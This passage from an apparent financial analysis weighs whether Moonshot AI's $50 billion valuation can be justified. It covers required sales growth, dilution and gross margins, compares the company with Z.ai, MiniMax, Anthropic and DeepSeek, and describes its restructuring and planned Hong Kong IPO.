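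| Multiple in 2031 | 15% a year | 20% a year | 30% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | $20.1 billion (82%) | $24.9 billion (90%) | $37.1 billion (106%) |
| 10 | $10.1 billion (59%) | $12.4 billion (66%) | $18.6 billion (79%) |
| 20 | $5.0 billion (38%) | $6.2 billion (44%) | $9.3 billion (56%) |

The sales Moonshot needs depend more on the future multiple than on the return investors ask for. Halving the multiple from 10 to 5 doubles the sales needed, while raising the return from 20 to 30 percent increases them by about half. Multiples tend to fall as growth slows, so a multiple of 20 in 2031 would probably require Moonshot to still be growing quickly.

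The required growth rate also depends on the starting revenue. If Moonshot reaches its target of $2 billion by the end of 2026, it needs to grow only 44 percent a year to reach $12.4 billion five years later. Falling prices make revenue growth harder. If the price of a token dropped by a third every year, as it did once between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot would have to sell about 2.5 times as many tokens each year to grow revenue by 66 percent.

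### How new shares raise the target

These calculations assume that October's investors keep the same share of the company until 2031. Their share will almost certainly shrink as Moonshot issues more shares, which is called dilution.

The May and July rounds each gave new investors about 10 percent of Moonshot. Someone who owned 10 percent before May and bought no more shares would have had about 9 percent after the May round and about 8.1 percent after the July round. Selling shares at a fair price doesn't make existing owners poorer, because the company receives cash in return. But if Moonshot spends that cash on training models, it has to earn the money back from them.

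If dilution reduces the October investors' stake by a fifth over five years, Moonshot has to be worth $156 billion instead of $124 billion for them to earn 20 percent a year. At ten times revenue, that requires $15.6 billion in sales and growth of 73 percent a year. A fifth is a cautious assumption, because two funding rounds a few months apart diluted Moonshot's shareholders by nearly that much. Moonshot also plans to give employees many more stock options because competitors are trying to hire its researchers, according to CnTechPost. Shares issued through those options bring in little or no cash.

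### What gross margin does to the answer

Valuing a company at ten times its sales doesn't account for how much of that revenue it spends on chips. Sales of $12.4 billion leave $7.5 billion for research and profit at a gross margin of 60 percent, and $3.7 billion at 30 percent.

If investors in 2031 pay 25 times Moonshot's yearly profit before tax, the company needs to earn about $5 billion a year before tax to be worth $124 billion. If it also spends $3 billion a year on research, marketing and administration, it needs a gross profit of about $8 billion. The sales required to produce that profit depend on its gross margin.

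| Gross margin | Sales needed in 2031 | Yearly growth from $1 billion |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | $13.3 billion | 68% |
| 45% | $17.8 billion | 78% |
| 30% | $26.7 billion | 93% |
| 15% | $53.3 billion | 122% |

At a margin of 60 percent, Moonshot would need about the same sales to justify its valuation as the revenue multiple implies. At 30 percent, the middle estimate for the company in 2026, it would need twice as much. At 15 percent, it would need more than three-quarters of Anthropic's current annual sales.

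The $3 billion for other spending may be too low. It is a little over four times the middle estimate for 2026, but research spending alone would reach $4.8 billion by 2029 if it doubled every year. If Moonshot needed $6 billion for other spending in 2031, its sales would have to reach $24 billion at a 45 percent margin.

### How the price compares with Z.ai, MiniMax and Anthropic

Z.ai and MiniMax are listed, so their market value changes every trading day. On 8 October 2026, two days after news of Moonshot's round, Z.ai was worth HK$313.5 billion and MiniMax HK$73 billion, 金融界 reported. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares had just closed at its lowest level in two years. The table converts these amounts at 7.84 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar and compares them with August's annualized revenue, which 晚点LatePost reported for both rivals. The gross margin shown for Z.ai covers only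 its API business, MiniMax's covers the whole company, and Moonshot's is the middle estimate.

| 8 October 2026 | Value | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple | Gross margin | Multiple of gross profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Moonshot | $50 billion | $1.0 billion | 50 | 30% | 167 |
| Z.ai | $40 billion | $1.6 billion | 25 | 25% | 102 |
| MiniMax | $9.3 billion | $0.8 billion | 12 | 18% | 65 |

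Relative to revenue, Moonshot's valuation was twice Z.ai's and more than four times MiniMax's. Moonshot would need a gross margin of about 49 percent for its valuation to be no higher than Z.ai's relative to gross profit.

The gap was much smaller when Moonshot and its investors were discussing the price. In early September Z.ai was worth $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), or 41 times its August revenue. Z.ai lost about 40 percent of that value in the next five weeks, while Moonshot's private valuation stayed at $50 billion. A private valuation changes only when a company sells shares, so it may not reflect a fall in the market.

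Anthropic, still private on 8 October, listed on 19 November and was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion annualises to $68 billion, so the valuation was about 26 times annualised revenue. In June, when Anthropic's last private round was the latest guide to its price, 虎嗅 put its multiple at 22 and OpenAI's at 34.

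Z.ai in October and Anthropic in November were therefore both valued at around 25 times revenue. Moonshot would have the same multiple at $50 billion if it reached its $2 billion revenue target. Moonshot's October investors seem to have paid in advance for sales that the company expected to reach in December. At 25 times revenue, sales of $1.5 billion would make the company worth $37.5 billion, a quarter less than the valuation at which they invested.

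Private investors have paid far more for DeepSeek relative to its revenue. China Money Network valued DeepSeek at about $74 billion in September. Its revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was $70 million, or $120 million annualized, which puts the valuation at more than 600 times revenue. DeepSeek's investors are paying almost entirely for its research and its future, so although Moonshot looks cheap by comparison, that doesn't show that either price is right.

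These multiples can change quickly. Z.ai and MiniMax both rose more than 20 percent during trading on 27 November (第一财经, *智谱、MINIMAX双双涨超20%*, 2026). MiniMax closed more than 19 percent higher on 3 December (马, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*, 2026) and gained another 17 percent the next day while the wider market fell (东方财富网, *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*, 2026). Those two closes raised its multiple by almost 40 percent.

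### Z.ai's shares before and after K3

Z.ai's share price shows what investors will pay for a company that has just taken the lead. According to 虎嗅, developers outside the United States learned on 13 June that Anthropic was cutting off their access to Claude Fable 5. Z.ai opened its new GLM-5.2 model to everyone the same afternoon. In a blind comparison of coding models, GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5, which these developers could no longer use.

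Nine days later Z.ai's shares reached HK$2,980, more than 25 times their January offering price. 虎嗅 calculated that the company's market value was about 500 times its annualized revenue. The calculation used March revenue, which Z.ai had probably far exceeded by June, but the multiple would have been very high on any plausible figure.

| Share price, HK$ | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sale price at listing, January | 116.20 | 165.00 |
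| Peak (Z.ai in June, MiniMax in March) | 2,980.00 | 1,330.00 |
| 15 July, the day before K3 | 1,732.00 | 259.60 |
| 8 October | 643.00 | 207.20 |

The prices for 15 July, taken during trading, come from 每日经济新闻's *MiniMax股价上涨13%，智谱股价上涨8.25%* (2026). Moonshot launched K3 the next day and took the lead among open-weight models from Z.ai, which had released the weights of GLM-5.2 33 days earlier. The Standard reported that the launch set off a fall in technology shares around the world. By 8 October, Z.ai's shares had fallen 63 percent from their pre-launch price and MiniMax's had fallen 20 percent. MiniMax had no comparable lead to lose, so the difference is consistent with investors having paid extra for Z.ai's lead.

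K3 cannot account for all of the fall, though. Z.ai's shares had already dropped 42 percent from their peak before K3 launched. According to 每日经济新闻, they also jumped nearly 30 percent on 21 July, five days after the launch and two days after Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers. Later in the summer and autumn, Z.ai sold a large number of new shares and the whole Hong Kong technology market weakened.

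Leading the open-weight models for a month made Z.ai one of the most expensive companies in the world relative to its sales, but it had lost most of that value by October. Moonshot's investors bought during a similar period, when K3 was in the lead. That lead lasted about three months at most, and K3.1 Pro now leads the open-weight models.

### The case for paying $50 billion

Moonshot set out to raise between $1 billion and $2 billion in July, but received so many offers from investors that it took $3.5 billion and closed the round early. Huang Lichong, president of the investment firm Huisheng International Capital, said in a 国际金融报 article republished by 金融界 that institutions really were competing for an allocation of shares.

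Investors had good evidence of growth. Annualized revenue rose tenfold between March and August, while by the backward calculation the valuation requires growth of 66 percent a year. If Moonshot met its December target, it would exceed the first year's requirement after about three months. Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions in July because it lacked chips, so August's revenue may understate demand. Investors' money can pay for more capacity, within the limits of American export rules.

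Anthropic shows that a company selling tokens to developers can become very large. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is about 3 percent of Anthropic's value after Anthropic's first day of trading. An investor who thinks several such companies will survive only has to believe that Moonshot can win a small part of the same market or lead in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell.

The price can make sense even if Moonshot will probably disappoint. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of being worth $1 trillion in 2031 and will otherwise be worth $27 billion. The probability-weighted average is $124 billion, which is what a 20 percent return requires. The investor would still have a 90 percent chance of losing almost half the money. 凤凰网 describes this reasoning when it writes that investors have mostly been buying the possibility that a lab wins. A fund with stakes in many companies can absorb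 that loss more easily than someone whose savings are all in Moonshot.

凤凰网 also compares today's labs with Amazon in 1997, when investors bought shares before anyone knew what kind of business it would become. It considers Moonshot's revenue better than that of an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies, such as SenseTime, which was known for image recognition and once worth more than HK$300 billion. Those companies had to win and carry out one custom project after another, whereas API customers can buy more of the same product without a new contract or a team of engineers.

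### The case against it

Huang Lichong also sees investors rushing to buy in before the listing. Moonshot raised money in less time than investors normally take to check whether a company deserves its last valuation. An investor who expects public buyers to pay more in a few months has less reason to ask what the business will earn in 2031. If each investor was partly betting on what the next one would pay, strong demand for the July round is weaker evidence of Moonshot's value.

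Fast revenue growth did not protect Z.ai's shareholders. The company's annualized revenue rose from about $250 million in March to $1.6 billion in August, but by October its market value had fallen by three-quarters from its June peak, because investors at the peak had priced in even more growth.

Another objection to the valuation is that every request takes computation, so sales can grow tenfold without producing much profit. Huang Lichong therefore thinks the figure to watch is what remains after inference, cloud services and payments to sales partners, rather than API revenue. To justify the valuation, Moonshot needs a gross margin well above any that Z.ai or MiniMax has reported for serving models at scale.

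The $50 billion valuation also depends on Moonshot continuing to meet several conditions at once. 凤凰网 lists seven, including a place among the best models, loyal users, falling inference costs and revenue that grows faster than spending on computing and research. If each had an 80 percent chance of being met and they were independent, all seven would be met only 21 percent of the time. The real chance is probably higher because they are not independent, and a better model would help with most of them. But one weak model could also hurt Moonshot on nearly all of them.

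According to 凤凰网, the most important condition is that a model must not lose much of its value within six months because of open competitors, price cuts or newer technology. Moonshot had to cut the price of its best model by a third after 99 days.

Investors will also have more companies to choose from. When Z.ai and MiniMax listed, few Chinese model developers were traded in Hong Kong, and Huang Lichong thinks buyers paid extra because there were so few. The model developer 01.AI and Kuaishou's video business, Kling AI, are preparing to list in 2027, and DeepSeek may do so too. Hong Kong's exchange handled 879 listing applications in the first three quarters of 2026, 金融界 reported. Huang expects investors to keep paying a premium for labs that have customers around the world and can become profitable, and thinks Moonshot could qualify but would have to meet a higher standard than before.

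Judging by its recent record, Moonshot could grow fast enough to justify a $50 billion valuation, but the margin assumed in that valuation is harder to justify. If the margin stays near 30 percent, Moonshot needs about $27 billion in sales by 2031, and its investors need an outcome closer to the trillion-dollar one than to steady success.

### Restructuring the company for a listing

Moonshot's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, would test its $50 billion valuation. The company had to change its legal structure first. Like many Chinese start-ups, it had raised dollars through a foreign-registered company that held its Chinese business. Chinese regulators have become stricter about listings by companies with this structure.

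Moonshot first asked for an exemption that would let it keep its old structure. In the spring it told shareholders that it would dismantle the structure instead, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO*. CnTechPost took this as a sign that an exemption was unlikely. Moonshot planned a joint venture so that its foreign investors, who had invested in dollars, could keep their stakes.

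In July the company sent investors a resolution to approve a Hong Kong listing, as *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* reported. On 29 July, the day the $35 billion round closed, it registered as a joint-stock company with Yang Zhilin as chairman. It was also bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulators' approval, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026).

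The restructuring was still unfinished on 10 September, according to DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, which relayed a South China Morning Post story. The story also reported that Moonshot was considering a later listing in Shanghai. DoNews reported that someone familiar with the matter denied the Shanghai plan the same evening.

### The Hong Kong plan

Moonshot reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong IPO in early September. The Standard, citing the financial news service IFR, reported a planned sale of about $3 billion in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027. A day later, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) put the amount at up to $5 billion and named Bank of America as the coordinating bank, with CICC, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs also involved.

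By October, Moonshot was expected to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that early meetings with investors could start that month and that the timing might still change. The share sale also needs approval from Chinese regulators, which limits Moonshot's ability to time it for when AI shares are doing well.

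New investors would own about 9 percent of Moonshot if it raised $5 billion on top of a $50 billion valuation, and less than 6 percent if it raised $3 billion. With so few shares for sale, a handful of eager buyers can push the price well above what most investors would pay.

A firmer test of the valuation comes when earlier investors can sell. MiniMax's first restrictions on share sales ended in July, six months after it listed, raising the tradable proportion of its shares from less than 10 percent to 46 percent, according to 虎嗅. Its share price almost halved, from HK$616.50 on 22 June to HK$323.80 on 7 July, using the July price in 钛媒体's *不到半年，MiniMax与智谱身价差6000亿港元了*. Moonshot's backers from December 2025 invested at a valuation of $4.3 billion. If they face a similar restriction after a listing in early 2027, they could start selling in the second half of that year. They would still make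 several times their money at half of October's price.
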